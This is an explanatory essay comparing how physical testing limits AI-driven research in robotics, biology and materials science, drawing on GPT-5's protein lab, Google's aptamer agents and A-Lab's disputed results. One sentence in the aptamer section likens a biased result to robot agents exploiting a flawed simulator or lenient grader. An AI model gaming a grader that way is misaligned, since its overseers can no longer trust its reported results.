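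Faster instruments could help a lab learn more from each failure. For example, a robot fingertip that records force a thousand times a second could show exactly when and how a mug starts to slip. If the fingertip takes 12 weeks to develop and saves four and a half weeks in every later hardware revision, the project needs three revisions to recover the development time. A project that needs only two would finish sooner without it.

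**Hedging the design** can let a team skip a test. According to the page, engineers gave the first GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Similarly, a team unsure whether mugs slip because of smooth fingertips or weak motors could improve both at once. This adds cost, weight and parts. If the robot with 100 critical parts gained another 20, its average time between breakdowns would fall from 100 hours to 83. Hedging also works only against problems that somebody has thought of.

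Together, these methods could greatly reduce the number of physical trials needed to improve a robot's grasp. They help much less in showing that failures are rare, unless engineers understand the causes of failure well enough to rule some out in advance.

### Learning ten times as much from each test

In an online discussion of how quickly robots could multiply, Tom Davidson suggested more generally that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each robot it builds. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Tenfold learning would act like a sudden tenfold increase in experience, after which costs would continue to fall along the same curve. If people would need 100 billion robots before the robot population could double in a month, a superintelligence would need only 10 billion.

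Another participant thought the advantage might keep growing. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson doubted the ratio would keep rising from ten to over a thousand, but agreed that it could become very large if people reached a plateau and the superintelligence didn't. A superintelligence might also discover better ways of doing research, as people did when they discovered the scientific method.

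For robotics, learning ten times as much from each experiment would be equivalent to running ten times as many experiments, which raises the maximum speed of research tenfold in the elasticity formula. The factor of ten is a guess, and it could be lower in practice. If a lab records only success or failure, 77 trials can't provide as much information as 770, however intelligent the AI is. A comparison using 77 trials can reliably detect only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more. The extra learning would have to come from richer measurements, such as video and force, or from knowledge the AI already has.

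A project that now needs six hardware revisions also can't cut that number tenfold, because the team still has to build and test at least one version, even if the first design works.

### Piloting the robots that already exist

One reader of *And then we get the robots* objected that a capable AI could simply pilot existing robots, and recalled a video, probably over ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table. The reader suspects such machines are more capable, cheaper and easier to mass-produce than the rest of the robotics industry would suggest.

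The SEAR results give the objection some support, because GPT-6 Astra did much better when it controlled the robot live than when it wrote a program in advance.

The essay's counterargument is that robot hands are much weaker and less sensitive than human hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, only 4. A robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors, while people can feel differences in texture of a few nanometers.

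How much this matters depends on the task. People who operate robots remotely often feel nothing through the robot's fingers, yet they can still fold sheets. Touch matters more for finding a coin in a pocket or carrying a heavy suitcase. The AI pilot would also need its own safety record before people trusted it in their homes.

A lab can find out whether hardware or software limits a robot on a particular task by having skilled people operate it remotely. If they succeed, the hardware is good enough and the problem is software. If they still fail after practice, the robot probably needs better hands, though an AI with faster reactions might manage with the current ones.

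## The same argument in wet-lab biology

Wet-lab biology, which works with liquids, cells and living tissue, faces the same limit as robotics because AI can propose experiments much faster than a laboratory can finish them. Biologists can run many early tests by the thousand in tiny samples, and AI agents have made real progress with these tests. Later tests take place in animals and people, where adding researchers doesn't make a disease develop or a side effect appear sooner.

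### From a design to a patient

Suppose a company wants a drug that blocks a harmful protein. It makes candidate molecules, often by growing cells that produce them, and runs an assay to measure how well each one binds the protein. It then tests the best candidates in animals, and the few that still look safe and useful go into clinical trials.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) puts one round of making and testing new proteins at three to six weeks. Staff have to order the gene, insert it into cells, grow the cells, break them open and purify the protein before they can test it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Dario Amodei, 2024) gives rough times for growing the cells and for the later steps.

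| Step | Typical time | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis of short DNA strands | About 10 days, including delivery and a binding test | Production, shipping and bench work |
| Growth of cells | Days, sometimes weeks | How fast the cells divide |
| Assay | Hours to days | The speed of the reaction |
| Animal study | Months or more | How fast the animal responds or falls ill |
| Clinical trial | Years, sometimes decades | The course of the disease, recruitment and regulation |

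Robots can take over the handling between these steps and work through the night, but the lab still can't make cells divide much faster. Gut bacteria can double every 20 minutes, while many human cells take about a day. Going from one cell to eight million takes 23 doublings, which is under eight hours for the bacteria and more than three weeks for the human cells. A lab can shorten this by starting with more cells, so that fewer doublings are needed.

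Clinical trials have both kinds of delay. Better administration could shorten recruitment and paperwork, but a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow its last patient for five years.

### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. More intelligence may add little to a laboratory with slow experiments, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei names three main limits on what intelligence can add in biology: poor data, the complexity of living things and "the speed of the physical world".

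Amodei nevertheless guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. His argument is about discoveries that give biologists a powerful new tool, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that together these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of the CRISPR system in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Since most such discoveries don't depend on each other, AI could pursue hundreds at once.

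The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because thinking alone could have removed only part of the 25-year delay. Those years included the experiments that showed what the system does in bacteria.

Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very skeptical of a hundred years in one. This makes sense if experiments impose a fixed delay. Suppose every new treatment needs three animal studies in a row, each lasting six months. No treatment would be ready after a year, however many the AI had started, but all of them could be ready after 18 months. Progress over a decade would then depend mostly on how many projects ran in parallel, and progress over one year on how long each experiment took.

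Amodei argues that clinical trials could also go faster, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. If the standard treatment helps 30% of patients and a new drug helps 35%, the formula for comparing two policies gives a trial size of about 1,370 patients per group. If the new drug helps 80%, about 12 per group are enough.

But a strong effect doesn't make rare harms easier to find. By the rule of three, a trial needs about 3,000 patients with no case of a serious side effect to show that it affects fewer than one in 1,000, however well the drug works. Amodei also cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken only two. Their trials could be quick because infections were so common that differences between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon showed. A drug against aging would lack that advantage,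 and Amodei suggests that AI would have to find faster ways to test it.

Some biologists object that AI can analyze data but can't produce more of it or make it better. Amodei replies that AI could act as a biologist, designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them. Software companies may still underestimate the work that follows. According to R&D World, Sajith Wickramasekara, whose company Benchling sells software to laboratories, thinks Silicon Valley has "no idea how medicines are discovered and developed".

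Later evidence supports Amodei's description of AI as a working biologist more than it supports the tenfold figure. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that two teams of AI agents, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, proposed new uses for existing drugs against leukemia and eye disease. Some of these reportedly worked in cells, but the slowest steps are still to come.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiment

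OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a problem with a short testing cycle, cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria). No cells have to grow during the test, so a lab can try a new recipe in about a day.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, the language model GPT-5 chose recipes for plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 microliters. Software rejected any plate the machines couldn't prepare. Robots in Boston then dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30°C for 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed in each well. GPT-5 analyzed the results, wrote notes on its findings and designed the next round.

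The project tested 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in six months. GPT-5's designs filled 480 of those plates over six rounds. Each recipe incubated for 20 hours, so incubating them one at a time would take 82 years. In parallel, six rounds of incubation take only five days, so most of the six months went to things such as preparing plates, waiting for machines and improving the process.

The best recipe made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per liter. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), once the model had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it set the record within three rounds and two months.

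It is hard to say how much of this was GPT-5's doing. Before the fourth round, the team improved the DNA and the lysate, and gave the model the paper that described the previous record. Lysate and DNA made up over 90% of the old recipe's cost, and the standard workflow put a fixed amount of each into every well, with 17% less lysate and 42% less DNA than the old recipe. Based on the published costs, these reductions seem to explain most of the saving per liter. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that produced more protein from less of the expensive ingredients, but no human team or simpler optimization program used the same robots for comparison.

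People prepared the lysate, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the robots' protocols. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and changed some stock solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately. They also retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes, and the record comes from those tests.

In the first three rounds, another language model scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist, but Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the designs it scored highest did better. The results also carried over only partly to other proteins, and one of the top recipes made six of twelve others in amounts large enough to see on a standard gel.

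### Google's false lead

Google's agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that bind a particular protein. The strand is the finished product, so a lab can skip the growing and purifying steps that proteins require. Each round took about ten days. If thinking took no time, a lab could complete about 36 rounds a year, compared with 9 to 17 for proteins.

In each round, the agents designed a pool of about 1,000 DNA strands. The lab mixed the pool with magnetic beads that carried the target protein, pulled out the beads and sequenced the strands that had stuck to them. A strand that was much more common on the beads than in the original pool had probably bound something.

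One target was myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. In the second round, the agents designed many G-quadruplexes, strands that fold into a compact four-stranded stack. In the raw results, the share of strands that became at least twice as common rose from 6.5% to 12.4%, but controls showed that many strands also stuck to bare beads or to other proteins. The share of binders that bound only myoglobin fell from 75% to 19%. After correction for the beads, the success rate among new designs fell from 10.2% to 3.7%.

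An agent used the sequencing data to determine that 97% of the indiscriminate binders were G-quadruplexes. The agents then switched most of the third pool to other shapes, and the success rate rose to 33.5%, with 72% of binders specific to myoglobin. For the other target, the blood-clotting protein thrombin, success rates over the three rounds were 0%, 26% and 42%.

Without the controls, the agents would have had good reason to design more G-quadruplexes. A program that the team trained on early results, before subtracting the effect of the beads, learned to favor G-quadruplexes. Robot agents make the same kind of mistake when they exploit a flaw in a simulator or a lenient grader, and speeding up their research only makes the error worse.

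Computer predictions couldn't have replaced the third round. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 computed scores on the myoglobin designs, and ten told binders from non-binders about as well as chance, or worse. The other two measured only how neatly the DNA folds, regardless of the target. Even for proteins, where prediction works better, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% to over 80% of the top-ranked designs typically fail in the lab.

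The new aptamers were also fairly weak. Tests of eight individual thrombin strands agreed well with the pooled results, but the four strong binders were all based on published designs. The myoglobin binders were not tested individually.

Delley and colleagues describe VERID, the software that Google built to let agents operate laboratory robots safely. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the volume in every well, and tests each set of commands on that copy before the robot runs them. When an agent issued a command to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, VERID rejected it because the tips spanned 72.0 millimeters and the trough measured only 71.2, so the agent used seven tips instead.

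VERID helped less with the behavior of the liquid. In a test with dyes and water, each step should have halved the concentration, but some dyes came out only 1.4 times as dilute. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person who watched the video found that the tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where they picked up too much settled dye and sometimes pressed against the floor. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimeters and mixing from bottom to top nearly fixed the problem.

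Google announced the work as part of a set of tools in an October 2026 Google Research post, *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

### Better tests or more tests

Drug companies have already tried running far more tests. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a collection of compounds became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Yet the cost of research and development per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

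Their explanation centers on predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores on a test and the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients. Scannell and Bosley modeled a company that screens many candidates, keeps those that score above a threshold and then finds out which ones work. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by just 0.1 can help as much as running 10 or even 100 times as many tests.

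A simplified version shows why. If test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate is

expected quality = ρ × m(N)

Here ρ is the correlation and m(N) is the average top score among N candidates, in standard deviations above the mean. The average top score grows slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 candidates to 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000.

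| Correlation ρ | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

Screening 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.4 gives almost as good a result as screening 100,000 with a correlation of 0.3. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the result about as much as screening ten times as many candidates.

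In robotics, the candidates could be policies, with a simulator as the test and performance on real robots as the outcome. An AI researcher that tries 100,000 changes in a poor simulator may do no better than one that tries 1,000 in a slightly more accurate one. A world model that correctly predicts only each policy's average performance can still be valuable as a test.

The same reasoning applies to using laboratory trials to predict field performance. A lab with tidy tables and familiar objects might gain more from making its scenes resemble real kitchens than from doubling its stations. It would still need field trials to check whether the new scenes were better predictors.

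Scannell and Bosley suspect that once a reliable animal model has led to good treatments for a disease, researchers no longer need it and move on to diseases whose models are less predictive. This may have raised the cost of drugs, though other changes could have too. Robotics could follow a similar path if labs first solve the tasks that simulators predict well, such as moving rigid boxes, and are left with tasks that simulators predict less well, such as handling towels and wet mugs.

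AI could help by inventing better tests, such as the improved cell and animal models Amodei expects. A lab can check a new model against old drugs whose effects in people it already knows, without waiting for another trial. If no drug has ever helped with a disease, the lab may have little to check the model against.

### What the Human Genome Project sped up

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, finished early largely because of better instruments. In the late 1990s, machines that drew DNA through thin capillaries replaced ones that used slabs of gel, which technicians had to pour by hand. The project was well suited to this kind of speedup because its goal was a measurement, and researchers could cut the DNA into fragments, read them on many machines at once and use computers to join the overlapping pieces.

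Sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, which has helped other research. Google's aptamer test, for example, depends on fast sequencing to count about 1,000 designs in one pool. But drugs became more expensive to develop over much of the same period, because knowing a gene's sequence doesn't reveal whether blocking its protein will help a patient.

The case therefore generalizes to steps where reading the result is the slow part. Automatic scoring and fingertips that record force could similarly speed up reading the results of robot trials. But a wear test can't be split into parts that run in parallel, as genome sequencing can. Neither can a study of a drug's effects after eight years, because following a hundred patients for a month each wouldn't show those effects.

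### Small samples and full-size robots

Ginkgo's machines produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months. Two ScaleEvals stations running around the clock could complete that many robot trials in less time. The larger difference is that each yield measurement provides more information than a robot trial. Copies of the same recipe on one plate typically varied by about 17%, so detecting a 20% increase in yield takes about 12 wells per recipe. Detecting a 20% increase in a robot's success rate, from 50% to 60%, takes 385 trials per policy.

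The gap is wider for hardware. A new recipe needs only different amounts of liquid, so a machine can prepare dozens on a plate smaller than a paperback. Even RoboBuilder's machines, which were made of toy bricks, each took people almost two hours to build.

Small-volume tests can mislead, though. The recipe that set the cost record made 3.04 grams of protein per liter in the larger tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there. A lab that relied on the wells alone would have ranked it last of the six best recipes.

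Shrinking a robot changes its behavior even more predictably. A half-length model with the same materials and proportions weighs an eighth as much, while its parts have a quarter of the cross-section. Its own weight therefore causes half as much stress, so a joint that holds in the model may fail at full size.

Robotics researchers can test some components as small samples. A team could flex hundreds of strips of artificial muscle on one machine and build hands only from the materials that survive.

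## The same argument in materials science, and how robotics compares

Materials scientists, who search for substances with useful properties, have already automated much of their testing cycle. In the best-known case, a team reported that its robots had made dozens of new compounds in 17 days, but the number it could still claim wasn't settled until a correction more than two years later. Robotics has a large advantage over both materials science and biology, because a robot usually survives a test and can run the next one. But some new robot parts can't be built until new materials are developed.

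### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out in a closed loop. Suppose a team wants a stronger metal film and can vary its composition, the furnace temperature and the heating time. The laboratory repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model predicts how strong the film from each untried recipe would be, and how far off that prediction might be. The software uses these predictions to choose a recipe.
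2. Machines mix the ingredients and heat them.
3. An instrument measures the film's strength.
4. The software adds the result to the model, which changes the predictions for similar recipes.

A recipe with a lower predicted strength can be the better one to try if its prediction is less certain. Say the strongest film so far scores 72. The model predicts 70 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 65 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has a 16% chance of beating 72 and B has a 32% chance, so B may be the better one to try. Researchers call this approach Bayesian optimization.

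Faster thinking shortens only the first and last steps. In *Quartet ferromagnetism in the small-exchange limit* (2026), physicists grew magnetic crystals by cooling a furnace from 1,050°C to 775°C over 200 hours, about 1.4 degrees an hour. Slow cooling helps crystals grow large, so the roughly eight days are part of the method.

### A-Lab's 17 days

The best-known self-driving laboratory is A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so, meaning that no other combination of compounds made from the same atoms would have much lower energy.

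For each target, one program proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published recipes for similar materials, and another chose a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which uses the angles at which a sample scatters X-rays to determine how its atoms are arranged. If the target made up half the product or less, a third program used the reactions seen so far to choose different ingredients.

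Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 targets in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, of which 37% worked. The initial recipes, which drew on published knowledge, produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and the other six needed later rounds of learning. The lab also used its own results to avoid some tests. If a new set of ingredients turned into the same intermediate compounds as an earlier set, heating it further was pointless, which could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes.

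Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 failed targets. The researchers made two of these themselves by grinding the products again and heating them to a higher temperature, which A-Lab's software had no way to request.

### Finding out what the robots had made

Other chemists disputed the results soon after publication. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reexamined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the materials were new.

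Their main objection was that the calculations considered only ordered crystals. In an ordered crystal, two metals might alternate like the colors on a chessboard, while in a disordered one either metal can occupy any square. About two thirds of the reported compounds were probably disordered ones that chemists already knew. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce nearly the same diffraction pattern, apart from a few extra lines that only the ordered crystal gives.

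Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated analysis was at the level of a complete novice. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had answered earlier criticism from Palgrave by saying that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After checking the other 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The corrected total is therefore 36 of 57, which still includes partly disordered versions of the targets. By that looser standard, A-Lab did most of what the paper reported, but there is now little support for the claim that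 it discovered new materials.

Journal procedure probably caused much of the delay before the correction. Even so, making samples faster had made checking them the limiting step. A-Lab made about 21 samples a day, so if an expert needed two hours to check each one properly, keeping up would have required more than five people working eight-hour days.

Two other studies also produced few new materials from predictions. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, made seven of 16 predicted materials in three days of experiments, but six of the seven had already appeared in the literature. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds from large databases of predictions. Four formed previously unreported ordered structures, only three of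 which matched a predicted structure. Ten others formed disordered versions.

AI could do some of this checking. Di Gianluca and colleagues had already chosen their targets when a more thorough search found older papers, one from 1974, on four of their compounds. A language model could search the literature before synthesis begins, and software can compare a diffraction pattern with both ordered and disordered models. Other checks still take time in the lab. To get purer samples of the new compounds, the researchers heated them at 1,000°C for a week.

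Choosing better targets would help too. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that stayed within a well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, and another that made none of 15. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, AI models look for new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven models found candidates by computation, up to four per run, but only one found a candidate with a plausible way to make it.

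A-Lab now completes its cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The director of the national laboratory that hosts it has the more modest goal of showing that AI can double the pace of science. By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold speedup of one part would double the overall pace if that part had previously taken about half the total time.

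### How many experiments the software saves

To measure how much a self-driving laboratory saves by choosing its experiments well, researchers calculate an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method / experiments needed by the self-driving laboratory

The reference method is usually random search. A laboratory that tries recipes at random needs about 69 tries to have an even chance of finding one of the best 1%, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12.

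*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that software reduces the number of tests needed by a median factor of six, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The factor tends to be larger when a recipe has more variables, and it also depends on the target. In one study, researchers tested a grid of 600 plastic structures three times each, for a total of 1,800 tests. Software matched the grid's best structure with 18 times fewer tests. When the researchers instead used the best structure the software had found as the target, the factor was 56.

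Only seven of the 33 factors listed come from new physical experiments with both methods. The others come from computer models or from replaying old data. Random search is also easy to beat, and the software's gains over people are smaller. In a computer model with a single variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and the software needed ten. In a larger comparison using recorded reactions, 50 chemists got yields 15% higher than the software's in the first five experiments. By the 15th experiment the software had overtaken them on average, and it later found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

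These factors are based on the number of experiments, not the number of days. Random experiments can all run at once, but software that learns from each result needs that result before it can choose the next experiment. If every sample took 200 hours, a lab with 69 furnaces could finish 69 random experiments in just over eight days, while 12 experiments in a row would take 100 days. Real laboratories compromise by choosing several recipes at a time.

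Robotics might not get the same savings, because a trial scored only as success or failure is a very noisy measurement. Adesiji and colleagues found in simulations that noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed in the most complicated search problems.

### A furnace and three first attempts

The chemists' early lead over the software probably came from what they already knew about similar reactions. Language models have learned from much of the same literature. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Schmidgall and colleagues at Google used Gemini 3 Deep Think to fit growth recipes to a particular laboratory's constraints in minutes. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide) from hot vapor in a furnace, succeeding at the first attempt.

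In *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙滔, 2026), Wang Haozhe, whose laboratory at Duke University took part, says that published recipes often work only with the original team's equipment and habits, so students try one setting after another in their own furnace. Before using Gemini's recipes, they had expected to need several more months. Kang Wenbin of City University of Hong Kong commented that ordinary self-driving laboratories reach an answer by running many experiments, while Gemini used knowledge it already had. Kang thinks Gemini's approach could be orders of magnitude more efficient if the result holds up.

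This is good but small-scale evidence that thinking can replace trials. A method that worked only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding three times out of three. The three materials are also chemically similar, so a recipe that suits one is more likely to suit the others. No comparison group used the same furnace without Gemini, so the months saved are an estimate.

The same project needed many more trials for a less familiar material. Wang's team wanted to make an MXene, a layered material of metal and carbon or nitrogen, which the laboratory had never made. The AI system suggested using a safer powder instead of titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with air, and produced more than 200 recipes. The team saw the expected signal after about 25 experiments but still has to confirm the atomic structure.

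Gemini's biggest savings therefore came where other laboratories had already done the experiments. A robotics lab could benefit similarly when it adapts a published grasping method to its own arms and cameras. A new kind of fingertip has no earlier results, so reasoning would probably replace fewer of the tests on it.

### From a sample to a factory

As 孙滔 points out, the hard part is often making something reliably a hundred times, rather than making it once. If a chip needs 1,000 flawless patches of a semiconductor, and each patch has a 99.9% chance of being flawless, only 37% of the chips will work.

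Larger batches also behave differently. The time heat takes to spread through a solid grows with the square of the solid's thickness. A kilogram of powder in the same shape as a gram is ten times as thick, so heat takes about 100 times as long to reach the middle. A furnace schedule that works for the gram may leave much of the kilogram unreacted. An engineer can calculate this effect in advance, but the effects of impurities and uneven gas flow are harder to predict.

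Large, high-quality sheets of semiconductor a few atoms thick have been hard to make with most methods, according to the American Institute of Physics. Vapor deposition is one of the more promising methods. In December 2026, the company CDimension launched a deposition machine meant to make these sheets uniform and repeatable enough for mass production, as Semiconductor Today reports in *CDimension launches CHub business unit to supply 2D materials and deposition tools*.

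Sometimes the laboratory method for making a material is unsuitable for large-scale production. The chemist Dmitri Talapin says in UChicago PME's *research reinvents mxene synthesis* that the traditional way of making MXenes was acceptable for early research but became a major obstacle to large-scale use. His team developed a vapor method that makes them at least 100 times more cheaply. A new production method can change the material, so some of the earlier tests may need repeating.

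Lithium-ion batteries took about two decades of research to reach the market, according to PYMNTS's *Google AI Discovers 800 Years’ Worth of Industrial Materials in One Click*. Only part of that time went to scale-up, so the two decades are a rough guide to how long the whole path from research to market can take.

### Three fields side by side

| | Robotics | Wet-lab biology | Materials science |
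|---|---|---|---|
| Time per test | Minutes for a policy trial, months for a wear test | Hours to days for an assay, because reactions and cells take time | Hours for many powders, a week or more for slow heating or crystal growth |
| Tests in parallel | One per station, because each needs a robot and a workspace | Hundreds or thousands per plate, because samples are tiny | A few per furnace for powders, many more for thin films |
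| Cost of a failed test | Usually a reset, sometimes a broken robot or object | A drop of liquid early on, possible harm to patients later | Ingredients and furnace time |
| Reuse of the test object | Thousands of trials, with gradual wear | Rare, because most tests use up the sample | Limited, because heating changes the sample, though a lab can regrind and reheat some |
| Quality of simulation | Good for rigid objects, weak for friction, cloth and wear | Good for many protein structures, poor for whole bodies | Good for the energy of ordered crystals, weak for disorder and for whether a compound will form |
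| Automatic scoring | Cameras work for many tasks, but false successes are common | Fast for light or DNA counts, which need controls | Fast for diffraction patterns, which software can misread |
| Final real-world trial | Months in homes or factories, longer for rare failures | Clinical trials, often years | Scale-up and use in a product, often years |
| Can the product help run the next tests? | Yes, because robots can handle objects and equipment | Sometimes, as with gene-editing tools | Sometimes, as with better sensors or magnets |

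Biologists can run by far the most tests in parallel. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells each, according to Scientific American. Matching that rate would take about 570 ScaleEvals stations running around the clock. Materials scientists are catching up where they can make small samples. *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* describes a new platform in Karlsruhe, Germany, for investigating thousands of material variants for solar cells and similar devices.

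### Where the comparison supports the claim about robotics

Experience in materials science and drug development supports the claim about physical testing most strongly for robot hardware, because its wear tests are as hard to shorten as long drug trials. In all three fields, automation has sped up early tests much more than late ones. Early tests that predict later results poorly can also lead researchers to choose the wrong candidates.

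A-Lab's software accepted diffraction patterns that looked right, much as the faulty detector in SEAR's simulated run counted failed attempts as successes. A robotics lab that automates its trials of robot policies without improving how it scores them could also produce results faster than anyone can confirm them.

But drugs and materials are poor guides to how fast policies can improve. A policy trial takes minutes and leaves the robot ready for another. Once a policy works, a lab can copy the file to a thousand identical robots in moments, with no step like scaling production from a gram to a kilogram. The lab still has to check that the robots are identical, and field trials take as long as before. The hardware does need a scale-up step, because molded factory parts can differ from the prototype's machined ones.

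### Robots that help with the next test

Robotics also differs from the other fields because its products can help more directly with testing. A better robot arm can reset scenes for other robots, load samples into test machines or carry them between instruments, whereas a new battery material does little to speed up the search for the next one.

Robots could also repair other robots. Replacing a worn finger is a handling task that a robot could do at any time of night. If a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of testing, cutting each repair from two days to an hour would give a lab nearly 50% more testing time. Robots are better at resets than repairs today. Even at A-Lab, though, the robots can't always recover by themselves from a jammed rack or a spilled sample. When the work stops, the system alerts a graduate student, who may try to fix the problem remotely.

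Robots can speed up tests in other sciences too. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents develop the robot skills for an experiment with quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The agents built a digital copy of the equipment, practiced in it, then refined the skills on real robots, while people set the goals and approved the plans. The finished procedure had 19 robotic stages and filled 96 wells. The samples then spent eight hours at 60°C, a wait that better robot skills couldn't shorten.

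Faster materials research could in turn improve robots. The touch-sensitive skins and artificial muscles in ARIA's program need materials that are still in development, so a robot hand that uses them has to go through two testing cycles in a row, one for the material and one for the hand. Suppose a team needs three two-week rounds of samples to find a good muscle material, 12 weeks to build the hand and 30 weeks to test it for wear. The project would take 48 weeks. If a self-driving laboratory found the material in a single round, it would still take 44. If that material then failed the wear test, the team would have to go back to making samples.
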